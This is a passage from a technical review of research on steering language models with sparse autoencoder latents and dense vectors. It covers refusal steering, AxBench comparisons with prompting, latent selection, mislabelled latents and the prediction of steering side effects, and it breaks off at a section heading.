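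The latent may also represent more than its label describes. The team tested this indirectly by multiplying the latent's natural activation instead of clamping it, which should change nothing on text where the latent is inactive. At a factor of 100, MMLU accuracy hardly moved, but refusals of harmless XSTest questions rose from 22% to 33%. At a factor of 500, MMLU accuracy was 1.8%, far worse than guessing, so the model had presumably stopped giving valid answers. The latent must therefore be weakly active on ordinary exam questions. But the experiment can't separate the two explanations. It multiplied the encoder's value from before the cut to 32 latents, so it amplified weak activations that the SAE normally discards, and a factor of 500 is itself a very large intervention.

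If the label were the problem, a better latent might solve it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a larger SAE could supply finer latents, or that combining several latents might work better than using one. But when they clamped latents 22373 and 20528 to 12 together, the model refused 90% of Wild Guard's harmless requests and scored 8% on GSM8K.

Later papers differ on whether choosing better latents helps. *Feature Guided SAE Steering for Refusal Rate Control* (2025) reports that latents selected by a more principled method made Llama-3 8B both 18.9% safer and 11.1% more useful. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a small core of latents shared by all kinds of refusal, plus a long tail of latents for particular styles and topics. It reports that steering along any refusal-related direction gave nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful and harmless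 requests, and that the choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused. Phi's two latents seem consistent with this, since clamping 22373 makes the model refuse more requests of every kind than clamping 20528 to the same value, and their effects converge at high values.

### Steering only when it is needed

The simplest explanation for much of the performance loss on unrelated tasks is that the steering was always on. A math problem doesn't call for a refusal, so steering with the refusal latent can only hurt performance on it. O'Brien and colleagues therefore proposed conditional steering, following *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024), which introduced a method called CAST for dense vectors.

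In their version, a separate 7-billion-parameter model, trained by Wild Guard's makers to spot unsafe prompts, reads each request first. If it classifies the request as unsafe, the team clamps latent 22373 to 12. Otherwise Phi-3 Mini runs normally, without the SAE. Phi-3 Mini refused 85.9% of the harmful Wild Guard requests and 9.1% of the harmless ones. It scored 66.2% on MMLU and 84.7% on GSM8K, close to the unsteered model's scores.

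These numbers look excellent, but they mostly reflect the accuracy of the classifier, which came from the same group as the benchmark and which the team also used to judge the refusals. Steering still damages the model's output on flagged prompts, though this matters less because the model is supposed to refuse them. A developer with a classifier this good could return a fixed refusal instead of steering, and the study doesn't compare the two. The team's better argument is that steering could handle borderline prompts, where the classifier is unsure. They also warn that attackers can fool classifiers, and suggest using the SAE's own latents for unsafe prompts as the trigger.

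CAST doesn't need a second model. It compares the model's activations with a "condition vector" that represents harmful content, and adds the refusal vector only if the angle between them is small enough. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) notes that CAST makes this check only while the model is processing the prompt.

CAST's weak point has turned out to be its trigger. In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran CAST on three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and all three scored 0% on GSM8K and on a second math test. They think CAST's rule misclassified the math problems as malicious prompts. The zeros may also partly reflect how they tuned a competitor's method. For toxic language, *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) found that CAST worked very well on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, lowered the MMLU score of a 1.5-billion-parameter one, and often failed to trigger on a small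 Gemma model.

AlphaSteer itself replaces the on-off trigger with a learned matrix Δ:

h' = h + λΔh

Here h is the model's activity and λ is the strength. Sheng and colleagues chose Δ so that Δh is close to zero for harmless prompts and close to a refusal vector r for malicious ones. For the first property, they collected activity from many harmless prompts, found the directions in which it has almost no component, and made Δ depend only on those directions. For example, if the third entry of the vector were always zero for harmless prompts, Δ could use only that entry. They then fitted Δ on malicious prompts, under this constraint, so that Δh is close to r.

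With AlphaSteer, Llama 3.1 8B resisted 92% of jailbreak attempts on average, up from 48%, and its GSM8K score rose from 81% to 84%. Adding r to every prompt made the model resist all the attacks, but it then answered only 4% of XSTest's harmless questions, down from 92%. AlphaSteer gave similar results on the other two models.

This is the best evidence so far that pushing a model toward refusal need not hurt its performance much on unrelated tasks, provided the push is close to zero on them. But r was a dense steering vector. Sheng and colleagues didn't try a latent's decoder direction in its place, though the method allows it, and they list larger models and reasoning models as untested.

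## AxBench: one latent against prompting and other steering methods on 500 concepts

AxBench, a benchmark released in January 2025 by Wu and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, tests how well different methods make a model bring up a given topic. It compares turning up a latent with prompting, finetuning and dense vectors on hundreds of concepts under one scoring rule, and the latents did badly. Earlier comparisons were much smaller. Anthropic's appendix compared latents with prompting on two political topics, and its May paper tried dense vectors in seven cases.

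### How the benchmark works

Wu and colleagues steered the instruction-tuned versions of two Google models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, which have 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. They steered at layers 10 and 20 of the smaller model and layers 20 and 31 of the larger. Google had already published SAEs for these models, and Neuronpedia had labeled the latents. For each of the four layers, the team drew 500 labels from Neuronpedia's lists and treated each as a concept. Typical concepts are "References to rental services and associated equipment" and "Terms related to root in mathematical contexts".

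Every concept therefore comes with a latent. The other methods learn from examples, which GPT-4o mini wrote by answering ordinary instructions in a way that included the concept. Gemma's unsteered answers served as counterexamples. Each concept got 144 examples in total, which cost less than one cent.

For the test, the steered model answers ten instructions from Alpaca-Eval, a collection of everyday requests, in up to 128 tokens each. GPT-4o mini then rates every answer 0, 1 or 2 on three scales. The concept score rates how well the answer incorporates the concept, the instruction score whether it is related to the request, and the fluency score whether it reads naturally. Wu and colleagues found that a single combined rating didn't work, because the judge usually overlooked a missing concept if the answer followed the instruction.

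The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

S = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Here C, I and F are the concept, instruction and fluency ratings, and S is 0 if any of them is 0. The highest possible score is 2.

### Scoring one answer

One of the paper's sample requests asks the model to explain natural selection, and the concept is "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences". Under strong steering with one of the methods, the model wrote a fluent paragraph about sunshine, laughter and a picnic, and never mentioned species or evolution. Under the judge's instructions, this should get 2 for the concept, 0 for the instruction and 2 for fluency. An ordinary average would be 1.33, two thirds of the maximum, but the harmonic mean is 0. (The ratings printed under this answer are 0, 2 and 1, the same as for the answer before it. They don't fit the text, so they look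 like a copying error.)

If the paragraph had touched on evolution, the instruction rating might have been 1, and the score would have been 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. A mediocre rating therefore lowers the score modestly, but a 0 on any of the three ratings makes the whole score 0.

With the SAE latent added at 4 times its maximum activation, the model wrote "Natural selection was a resounding success!" and described the species as guests at an event. The judge gave this response 1, 1 and 2, for an overall score of 1.2. With a prompt instead, the model gave a proper explanation in a slightly cheerful tone, using birds' beaks as an example. The judge gave it 1, 2 and 2, for an overall score of 1.5.

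The instruction rating measures only whether the answer is on topic. Wu and colleagues told the judge to ignore how informative or coherent the answer was, so an error-filled explanation of natural selection could get the top score on this rating. AxBench would not detect the kind of damage that steering did to Phi-3 Mini's arithmetic.

### Prompting wins by a wide margin

The prompting baseline puts a short set of instructions, written by GPT-4o mini for each concept, before the user's request. Full finetuning retrains all the model's weights on the examples that contain the concept. LoRA uses less compute by training only a small add-on to the weights, and LoReFT trains a small edit to the model's activations. "Difference in means" is the dense steering vector described earlier, built from the examples and counterexamples.

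AxBench introduces the remaining method, ReFT-r1. It also adds a single direction to the residual stream, but learns that direction by training. The training favors a direction that makes the model more likely to write the example answers when added, and whose strength in the model's activations on a text shows whether the concept is present.

| Model and layer | SAE latent | Difference in means | ReFT-r1 | LoRA | Full finetuning | LoReFT | Prompting |
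|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, layer 10 | 0.177 | 0.297 | 0.633 | 0.637 | 0.637 | 0.701 | 0.698 |
| 2B, layer 20 | 0.151 | 0.178 | 0.509 | 0.641 | 0.714 | 0.722 | 0.731 |
| 9B, layer 20 | 0.191 | 0.322 | 0.630 | 0.602 | – | 0.777 | 1.075 |
| 9B, layer 31 | 0.140 | 0.158 | 0.401 | 0.580 | – | 0.764 | 1.072 |
| Average | 0.165 | 0.239 | 0.543 | 0.615 | 0.676 | 0.741 | 0.894 |

Wu and colleagues ran full finetuning only on the small model and only for 20 concepts, to save computing time.

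The lowest score above zero is 1, for an answer rated 1 on all three scales. If AxBench computed the harmonic mean for each answer separately, as its definition implies, an average of 0.165 means that at least 83% of the latents' answers scored zero, even with the best of 14 strengths chosen for each concept. By the same reasoning, more than half the answers from prompting the 9B model scored above zero.

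The dense vector's lead over the latent is smaller than its average score suggests. It beat the latent on about 59% of concepts, counting ties as half, whereas prompting did so on about 95%. Prompting also improved a lot from the small model to the large one, but the steering methods didn't.

All the steering methods had the same trade-off. As Wu and colleagues increased the steering strength, the instruction score fell steadily. The concept score kept rising in the later layers, but in the earlier layers it rose and then fell.

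AxBench also has a detection test, in which each method has to tell texts that contain a concept from texts that don't. The score is the chance that a text with the concept gets a higher reading than one without, so guessing gives 0.5. The SAE latents scored 0.695, while a simple classifier that counts words scored 0.914. Wu and colleagues then dropped the Neuronpedia pairing and picked, for each concept, whichever latent best separated the training examples. Detection rose to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. Linear probes, which are directions trained only to detect the concept, scored 0.940 at detection but 0.098 at steering, lower than the latents.

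### Is the comparison fair to latents?

AxBench takes its concepts from the SAE's own labels, so every concept has a matching latent, but this may still put the SAE at a disadvantage. If GPT-4o mini labeled a latent badly, the latent is scored on a concept it doesn't represent, while every other method learns directly from the label. A low score can therefore mean a bad latent or a bad label. Wu and colleagues say the poor results at least partly reflect the limits of automatic labeling. For the 2B model, they also had to use SAEs trained on the base model, because nobody had released any for the instruction-tuned version.

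The task also suits prompting, because success means inserting a topic into an answer where it often doesn't belong, and the team told GPT-4o mini to write prompts that ask for that. Other tasks might favor latents. Wu and colleagues cite a code-generation study in which SAEs worked best for stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for searching text.

Still, most proposals for steering with a latent are ways to get more of some topic or behavior into a model's answers. On that task, a paragraph of instructions worked far better and needed no SAE.

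### Adding against clamping

Wu and colleagues added each latent's direction in their main runs. When they repeated the test with clamping, using 14 targets from 0.4 to 100 times the latent's maximum activation, the average score fell from 0.165 to 0.088. Clamping scored much lower than adding on the 2B model (about 0.06 against 0.16) but only slightly lower at layer 31 of the 9B model (0.120 against 0.140).

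Small clamping values affected the model much as large ones did, raising the concept score and lowering the instruction score. This is surprising because the latent is inactive on most tokens, and on those tokens clamping it to 0.4 times its maximum activation should have the same small effect as adding 0.4 times the maximum.

Wu and colleagues don't explain the trend, but their printed formula suggests a possible cause. Clamping normally subtracts the latent's natural activation, but their formula subtracts the encoder's raw reading, without the offset and activation function that turn most readings into zero. Suppose the raw reading on some token is −2. The latent's activation there is 0, so clamping it to 0.1 should add 0.1 d_i. With the raw reading, clamping adds (0.1 + 2) d_i, or 2.1 d_i, and lowering the target further hardly changes this. The formula may only be shorthand, but if the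 team's code follows it as printed, AxBench tested something different from Anthropic's clamping, and its low clamping scores are weak evidence about that method.

### Latents that read and latents that write

The detection results suggest that the way people choose latents is part of the problem. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) develops this argument in reply to AxBench. It distinguishes input latents, which mainly respond to patterns in the text the model reads, from output latents, which mainly affect the words the model writes.

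Both of their scores start from the 20 words that a latent's decoder direction promotes most, according to the logit lens. This standard tool applies the model's final step directly to an internal vector, converting it into word probabilities.

For the input score, they collect 20 to 100 sentences on which the latent fires strongly, take the token in each sentence where it fires most, and compute the fraction of these tokens that are on the list of 20. If the latent fires on "primary" and its direction also promotes "primary", the score is high.

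For the output score, they give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and steer hard with the latent. They then look at the model's prediction for the next word and find the listed word that ranks highest in it. With r for that word's rank, p for its probability and |V| for the number of words in the vocabulary, they compute

P = (1 − r/|V|) p

The output score is P with steering minus P without it. Because a vocabulary has hundreds of thousands of entries, the first factor in P is almost exactly 1 for any word near the top of the ranking. The score is then close to the probability that the model gives the best listed word under strong steering. Computing the score takes one run of the model per latent and no examples of the concept.

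Two latents in Gemma 2 illustrate the difference. The first, in layer 8, has a list of variants of "primary", an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. With moderate steering, the model's text wasn't related to "primary". With strong steering, it wrote "She saw a school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The latent seems to signal to later layers which word the model has just read, so turning it up makes the model write what would normally follow that word. The second latent, in layer 22, has a list of variants of "hair", an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At a suitable steering strength, the model wrote about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess.

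Arad and colleagues scored 100 random latents in every layer of both Gemma models. In the first half of the layers, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, it was the reverse, and in between, both scores were low. Very few latents scored high on both. Some of these had odd effects. For example, a "contact" latent made the model write "lenses" over and over.

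They then steered with the latents and counted how many of the listed words appeared in 20 tokens of new text. Keeping only latents with output scores above 0.9 raised the average count from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4, while discarding the same number at random had no effect. This test is close to circular, because the output score already measures whether steering makes the listed words likely. AxBench is a better test because its judge rates the text for the concept in the label, without seeing the list.

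### How far selection closes the gap

Arad and colleagues reran the SAE part of AxBench on the 9B model, dropping latents with output scores below various thresholds. They reused Wu and colleagues' published scores for the other methods.

| Method | Who ran it | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latents, no selection | Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latents, no selection | Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
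| SAE latents, output score at least 0.01 | Arad and colleagues | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE latents, output score at least 0.1 | Arad and colleagues | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | Wu and colleagues | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting | Wu and colleagues | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement that makes latents competitive with supervised methods. The improvement is real, but a good part of it did not come from selecting latents. Their unfiltered latents already scored 0.387 at layer 31, against 0.140 in the original study. Selection raised the score over their own unfiltered baseline by 86% at layer 20 and by 21% at layer 31.

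They suggest that the higher baseline comes from a different random sample of instructions or from an unstable judge. Their steering method may also contribute, since they describe scaling the push by the activation of whichever latent is strongest at that point, whereas Wu and colleagues scale it by the chosen latent's own maximum. Whatever the reason, the claim that latents beat ReFT-r1 at layer 31 compares scores from two different setups. If the new setup also raised ReFT-r1's score, ReFT-r1 might still be ahead. At layer 20, they report that the selected latents reach 90.7% of the best method's score, but that percentage matches a comparison with LoRA's 0.602. Compared with ReFT-r1's 0.630, it would be 87%.

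The filtered averages also cover only the concepts whose latents passed. In the random sample, a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of latents, and the headline results use 0.1. ReFT-r1 and prompting had to handle every concept, including those with no usable SAE latent. The filtered score therefore measures how well steering works once somebody has found a good output latent, but a person with a particular concept in mind may find that none exists. Prompting still scores about twice as high as the best selected latents.

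Arad's distinction also means that a poor AxBench score is weak evidence that a label is wrong about what activates the latent. The "primary" latent responds to the word very reliably, and its label would fairly describe when it fires, but steering with it produced "school".

### A single latent with a fading push

Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, a study from ETH Zurich, picks latents differently. Xie runs the same prompts with and without an instruction such as "answer in JSON" and notes which latents are most active on the last token before the model starts to write. Xie discards latents that are prominent in both cases. For JSON, this removed two general programming latents and left three whose labels all mention JSON. Xie then steers with a single latent instead of a group, because many of the most active latents track things like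 punctuation.

The other change concerns timing. A constant push often made the model repeat one word ("Since Since Since"), so Xie lets it fade as the model writes:

x' = x + α_t d_i, with α_t = α / (1 + ωt)^k

Here t counts the tokens written so far, α is the starting strength, and ω and k set how fast the push fades. With ω = 1, k = 3 and α = 600, the push is 600 on the first token, 75 on the second and 22 on the third, and it drops below 1 at the ninth. Xie also rescales each steered vector to its original length, so a push of 600 mostly changes the vector's direction.

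Xie used fading steering only for math, on the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Xie reports that steering with a latent associated with reasoning made the models work through school problems step by step and outperformed steering with a dense vector. The steering is almost gone by the time the model reaches the arithmetic, so the latent can only have changed how the answer starts. Xie compares the effect to adding a guiding word to the prompt. A more limited version steers Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 only at the first token to start step-by-step reasoning.

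On formatting instructions, Xie kept the strength constant, and the results were uneven. These are from the instruction-tuned 9B model, as the percentage of answers in the right format:

| Method | JSON | Lowercase only |
|---|---|---|
| Dense vector | 97.6 | 95.6 |
| Best single latent | 43.9 | 92.2 |
| Second latent | 25.6 | 91.1 |
| Words in the prompt | 67.1 | 80.0 |

The lowercase prompt included a full instruction, while the JSON prompt just had the word "JSON" at the end. Both lowercase latents beat the instruction, the opposite of the AxBench result, though one plain sentence is a weaker prompt than the ones GPT-4o mini wrote for AxBench. Xie summarizes the formatting results as a match between latents and dense vectors. That holds for lowercase but clearly not for JSON, where the third candidate latent scored 0 even though its label was about JSON. The study ran each experiment only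 once.

### Neurons as ready-made steering vectors

SAEs became popular because individual neurons seemed too muddled to interpret. Two posts from the Anthropic Fellows program revisit that question by examining what a neuron writes instead of what makes it fire. A neuron in a transformer's feed-forward layers adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation. It is therefore much like a steering vector that the model switches on in certain contexts, and it requires no extra training.

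Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The texts that activate this neuron look unrelated, and the automated description of them doesn't mention John, but the neuron has a single effect on the output. Arad and colleagues' "hair" latent is similar, because its effect on the output was clear although the tokens it fired on gave no hint of it.

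The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), uses neurons in open-weight models to steer the models and to detect harmful text. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, using the passages that activate them most, automated descriptions, and a readout of what each neuron's output vector promotes. Shone and Dunlap report that the chosen neurons' output vectors steer a model about as well as trained methods do. As detectors of harmful text, the neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

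If the steering result holds up, it further weakens the practical case for SAEs. On AxBench, a latent's main advantage over a dense vector was that it needed no labeled examples, and a neuron doesn't need them either. The claim covers only trained methods, not prompting, so prompting's lead, the largest gap on AxBench, would remain. An SAE might still have latents for concepts that no single neuron can steer toward, since it can have many more latents than a layer has neurons.

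## Latents whose labels do not predict what steering does

A latent scores badly on AxBench if it steers poorly or if its automatic label is wrong, and the average score doesn't show which. Separating the two causes requires testing individual latents on several prompts and at several strengths. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) did this on a public model to test Anthropic's claims about Claude 3 Sonnet.

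The team steered Llama 3.1 8B with latents from Llama Scope, a public set of SAEs with about 32,000 latents for each of the model's 32 layers. OpenAI's o4-mini had labeled the latents based on texts that activate them. The team shows one steered answer per setting, cut off after 70 tokens, and says its examples aren't a representative sample. The study can therefore show that labels sometimes fail to predict what steering does, but not how often.

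### What held up on Llama

Ronge and colleagues tried to reproduce three of Anthropic's results: that a latent can fire on one concept in several languages, that it fires more strongly on texts closer to the concept, and that steering with it adds the concept to the text or removes it.

All three tests supported the label of latent 9463 in layer 18, "mentions of coffee and related terms". The latent fired on coffee words in English, German and Japanese versions of the same passage, although it missed "portafilter", "ristretto" and "crema". The team wrote 16 sentences, four for each grade on Anthropic's 0-to-3 relevance scale, and the latent's activation rose with each grade. Without steering, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with a margarita. At a steering coefficient of 2, it wrote about coffee. At −2, it completed a sentence about a Brazilian crop served at Swedish breakfasts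 with "100% natural" instead of "100% Arabica coffee".

Some of the more abstract labels also predicted what steering did. With a latent for regret and mourning set to 10, the model's narrator described "the day I lost my sight" as the best thing that had ever happened to them.

These coefficients are on a different scale from Anthropic's. According to the study's appendix, the coefficient multiplies the latent's vector directly, whereas Anthropic counted in multiples of the latent's maximum activation. The main text describes a third method, which scales the latent's existing contribution and so would do nothing on tokens where the latent is inactive. The team's comparison with Anthropic's safe range of −5 to 5 is therefore loose.

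### Coffins and mornings

A latent in layer 29 has the label "references to coffee", but it fires on the letters "coff" in both "coffee" and "coffins". The team gave the model the start of a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The model wrote "coffin" without steering and "casket" with the latent at −20.

The latent labeled "the word 'Morocco' and its variations or related concepts" is a better warning, because steering on a single prompt can seem to confirm the label. Asked for a country in North Africa, the unsteered model named Algeria. With the latent at 10, it named Morocco and described Rabat and Casablanca. But the latent also fires on "morsel" and "moral". With the latent at 15 and the prompt "My day starts", the model wrote about waking up in the morning, its morning routine and getting to school in the morning, and never mentioned Morocco.

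A defender of latents could answer that only the label is wrong. The latent fires on "mor" and makes the model write words containing "mor", so its input and its effect agree, and a second steering prompt was enough to expose the mistake. That seems right to me, but it doesn't answer an important objection from Ronge and colleagues, who argue that a string of letters isn't the kind of human concept researchers train SAEs to find. The defender might add that Anthropic's largest SAE had about a thousand times as many latents, but the study doesn't test whether larger SAEs have fewer latents like this.

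A third latent, labeled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences", also fires on the exposure of a photograph. Steering it at −10 removed the word "exposure" from an answer about camera settings, which suggests that the latent tracks the word. But it also removed the model's advice to wear protective glasses during chemistry experiments, which didn't contain the word. With one sample per prompt, we can't tell whether the latent mixes several meanings or the second change was chance.

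### Many latents for coffee

The team found more than 150 latents with "coffee" in the label across the 32 layers, including five in layer 18. To test whether those five labels mark real differences, they wrote ten phrases to fit each label, such as "barista" and "corner café" for the one about cafés, and measured how strongly each latent fired on each list. The matching latent was the most active on only two of the five lists. The latent for "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" scored 0.48 on its own list, which included "espresso" and "Merlot", while another coffee latent scored 3.38 on the same list.

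Labels also leave out how much a latent depends on context. The drinks latent fires after "cup of" and "drank", even in "cup of poison", but not on the word "coffee" alone. Another latent fires on "Africa" in "coffee from Africa" but not in "zebras from Africa". Some labels are hard to connect with the latent's activity at all. One latent that supposedly stands for climate change is active on 96.67% of all tokens.

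A latent with these problems can still work for steering, as the team's best coffee latent did despite having four near-duplicates. The problems matter for people who choose latents by searching a list of labels, which is how AxBench and many others started. Selecting latents by their effect on the output, as Arad and colleagues did, avoids the problem because it doesn't use the label.

### Sensitivity to strength and layer

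Another latent, labeled "references to the effects of coffee on health", changed the model's favorite drink from a margarita to coffee at a coefficient of 5. At 6 and 8, the model named a cup of hot tea before mentioning coffee, and at 8 its grammar began to break down. A tennis latent changed the model's favorite sport from baseball to soccer at a coefficient of 1, and to tennis at 2. A latent for "pigeons and airborne topics" changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin, and raising the coefficient from 2 to 10 never produced a pigeon.

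Ronge and colleagues take the tennis case as a sign that steering can involve detours, but it could also be chance. The model chooses each word partly at random, so steering toward tennis may have raised the probability of "tennis" from, say, 2% to 10%, and the model still happened to produce "soccer". One transcript per strength isn't enough to check this, but the probability of "tennis" as the next word at each coefficient would be, and it would be easy to measure. The pigeon result is harder to attribute to chance, because the robin appeared at all three strengths.

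The team's impression was that steering works best in the middle layers of the model. Steering early layers tended to produce chaotic text, and steering late layers tended to have little effect. The team didn't measure this systematically.

Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, question the practice of choosing one layer in advance. They estimate how much each layer's vector matters for the next word by multiplying the vector with the gradient of that word's log-probability. For each token, they keep only the vector from the layer with the highest normalized score, then train a single SAE on this mixture. In Llama 3.2 1B, with 64 latents active per token, putting the SAE's reconstruction back into the model lowered the error of its next-word predictions by 0.20, while a standard single-layer SAE raised it by 0.10.

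Some of that gain may come from the procedure. The actual next word helps decide which layer gets the reconstruction, so the choice of layer carries some information about that word. Zeng and colleagues point out that the vector the SAE encodes depends only on the preceding text, but the choice of layer still depends on the next word. In any case, better reconstruction isn't evidence that the labels of these latents predict what steering does.

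How far one can push before the text falls apart also differs between models. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* has comparable figures for three of them, using the variety of words in the steered text relative to the unsteered text. In Gemma 2 2B, a push about a quarter as long as the average vector left the variety at 98%, and one twice as long cut it to 36%. In Llama 3.1 8B, a push of 29% left it intact. In Qwen3 1.7B, a push of 32% with one latent cut it to 46%. (Qwen's vectors are shorter on the text it writes itself, which may be why it broke earlier.)

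One explanation for such limits, reported in the forum post *a geometric account of activation steering through angle*, is that adding a direction can change the length of the activation vector a lot. Some researchers therefore rotate the vector toward the direction and keep its length fixed. According to the post, this steers better on several benchmarks when combined with a few other tricks.

### One latent across five strengths

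Researchers usually validate a latent's label by steering with that latent alone at one strength. *Steering grids* mainly argues that steering at other strengths, or with several latents together, can show effects the label misses. Its main example is latent 26221 in Qwen3 1.7B, which the paper labels "AI self-disclaimer" because it fires most on answers such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions".

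The experiment measured how often the model's answers contained a disclaimer when it was asked eight questions about itself, such as "Are you sentient?", 12 times each at every steering strength.

| Push along the latent's direction | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer (%) | 3.1 | 72.9 | 87.5 | 34.4 | 0 |
| Answers flagged as broken by the usual check (%) | 10.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.1 |

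In the left half of the table, pushing against the latent's direction removes disclaimers, as the label predicts. In the right half, pushing along the direction also removes them, although it should keep them or add more. At +500, the model often wrote in a different voice, for example "I am deep in contemplation and introspection". The researchers conclude that the label describes the texts on which the latent is normally active, and that pushing further along the same direction produces something else.

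The usual check for broken text flags nothing at +500. It looks for very short answers and for words or characters repeated many times in a row, so it misses answers that keep reusing the same phrases. When the researchers counted answers with no repeated five-word sequence and a reasonably varied vocabulary, 89 of 96 passed without steering and only 12 of 96 at +500. Steering at this strength does produce a contemplative voice, but it also damages most of the answers, so a fluent excerpt in a published transcript may come from a small minority of the outputs.

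Gemma 2 2B gave a cleaner case. Its latent 3997 has a similar label, about AI disclaimers and comparisons with humans. Steering it to −200 reduced disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1% of answers, but it also increased a collective "we" voice, which the label does not suggest, from 5.6% to 100%. Of the answers, 88.9% passed the stricter check.

I think the best defense of the labels is that a latent's activation can't go below zero, so −200 isn't a state the latent can be in. The "we" voice is then an effect of the opposite direction, which the label never covered. This defense doesn't work for Qwen's latent, where a positive push caused the change. There, defenders can point out that the text was repetitive and that the label came from the study's own set of answers rather than a large body of text. The researchers concede that a wider search might have turned up the contemplative voice.

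To test how common such switches are, they also fixed a rule in advance and applied it to the 50 Qwen latents most associated with the model's philosophical vocabulary. The rule didn't flag latent 26221, and they rejected the one latent it did flag after inspecting it, so they give no estimate of how often labels fail in this way. The test was unlikely to find a clean case because the steering strengths that change Qwen's voice already damage the text.

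### What single latents hide

The same study steered with three Qwen latents at once, labeled as concerning philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers, and wonder at the cosmos. Pushing any one of them to −500 left a recipe for tomato soup intact. With all three at −500, the model sometimes wrote the outline of a recipe with invented codes in place of the ingredients. This pattern appeared in 7 of 72 answers to the study's six prompts.

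The combined push is nearly twice as long as a single one, so it should be compared with one latent at −1000, which gave 1 such answer in 90. Pushes of that length in random directions gave 6 in 2,400. The team also pushed five other sets of three latents, all active on recipes and similar text. These gave no such answers in 360, though some damaged the text in other ways.

A reader would not have guessed from the three labels that the latents had anything to do with soup. The result also weakens the common inference that a latent does not matter if steering against it changes nothing. Other latents can make up for the loss.

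The effect of combining latents was less clear in Llama 3.1 8B. Pushing three latents to the negative side broke 20.8% of the answers to ordinary requests, and pushing a single latent equally far broke 12.5%, a difference within the margin of error. Pushes of similar size in random directions broke none. So the direction of the push matters in Llama too, but some of the apparent effect of combining latents may come from the larger size of the combined push.

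### Predicting side effects before steering

If labels are unreliable, other properties of a latent might better predict how it will steer. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) tested this on 300 latents in each of four models: GPT-2 small, Pythia 70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Duan added each latent's direction only at the last token of a short Wikipedia passage and recorded the change in the model's scores for every possible next word. The passages included some on which the latent fires strongly and some on which it hardly fires.

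One of the two outcomes Duan tried to predict is stability, meaning whether steering has the same effect in different passages. With Δ_i for the change in the scores in passage i, and Δ̄ for the average change, the stability of a latent is the average over passages of

cos(Δ_i, Δ̄)

The cosine is 1 when two changes point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. Duan measures stability both with and without the minus signs, and the practical test uses the unsigned version. Suppose steering raises the score of "tea" by 2 in one passage and lowers it by 1 in another, with no other changes. The average change is +0.5, so the two changes have cosines of 1 and −1 with it. The signed stability is 0, but the unsigned stability is 1, the highest possible score, even though the latent has opposite effects in the two passages.

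The other outcome is collateral spread, the number of latents in a later layer that change by more than a threshold. Duan divides this by the size of the change in the word scores, so that a latent doesn't look clean merely because it has little effect.

The predictions use only measurements made without steering, including how often the latent fires, how close its direction lies to those of other latents (Duan calls this crowding), which other latents fire with it, and how strongly its direction directly affects the word scores. Duan combines these in a simple regression and tests it on latents left out of the fitting. The correlation between predicted and actual rankings ranged from 0.40 in Gemma to 0.59 in Pythia for signed stability, and from 0.38 in Gemma to 0.63 in Llama for the raw count of disturbed latents. Firing frequency or activation size alone gave much lower correlations.

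Duan then used the predictions to pick latents that should steer cleanly and latents that should steer messily, and compared the two groups on new passages. Each group had 25 to 32 latents.

| Model | Stability, clean / messy | Collateral spread, clean / messy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 / 0.538 | 3.486 / 4.010 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.879 / 0.803 | 0.682 / 0.707 (not significant) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 / 0.214 (not significant) | 0.433 / 0.450 |
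| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 / 0.212 (not significant) | 0.209 / 0.281 |

The method only partly transfers between models. In Llama, the chosen latents disturbed about a quarter fewer other latents for the same effect, which could be useful, but they were no more stable. Crowding was the best single predictor in GPT-2, while the direct effect on word scores best predicted collateral spread in Pythia and Llama. Replacing Llama's SAEs with ones four times as wide kept most of the predictive power, but choosing latents this way then improved stability instead of spread, and did so less reliably. A practitioner would have to steer a few hundred latents to refit the regression for each new SAE.

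The low stability scores in Gemma and Llama seem to me more important than the predictions. At around 0.2, a latent's effect in one passage mostly doesn't resemble its average effect, even for latents chosen as clean. Someone who reads a single transcript from such a latent sees one of many rather different effects. Defenders can reply that Duan adds each direction at a strength of 1, probably much weaker than in most published transcripts, and measures the effect on one next word instead of a whole answer. A stronger push might overwhelm the differences between passages, although strong pushes caused other problems in the studies above.

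Duan's scores also don't depend on a latent's label. A latent that reliably made the model write "casket" would score well on stability even if its label had nothing to do with caskets.

### One vector, four tasks

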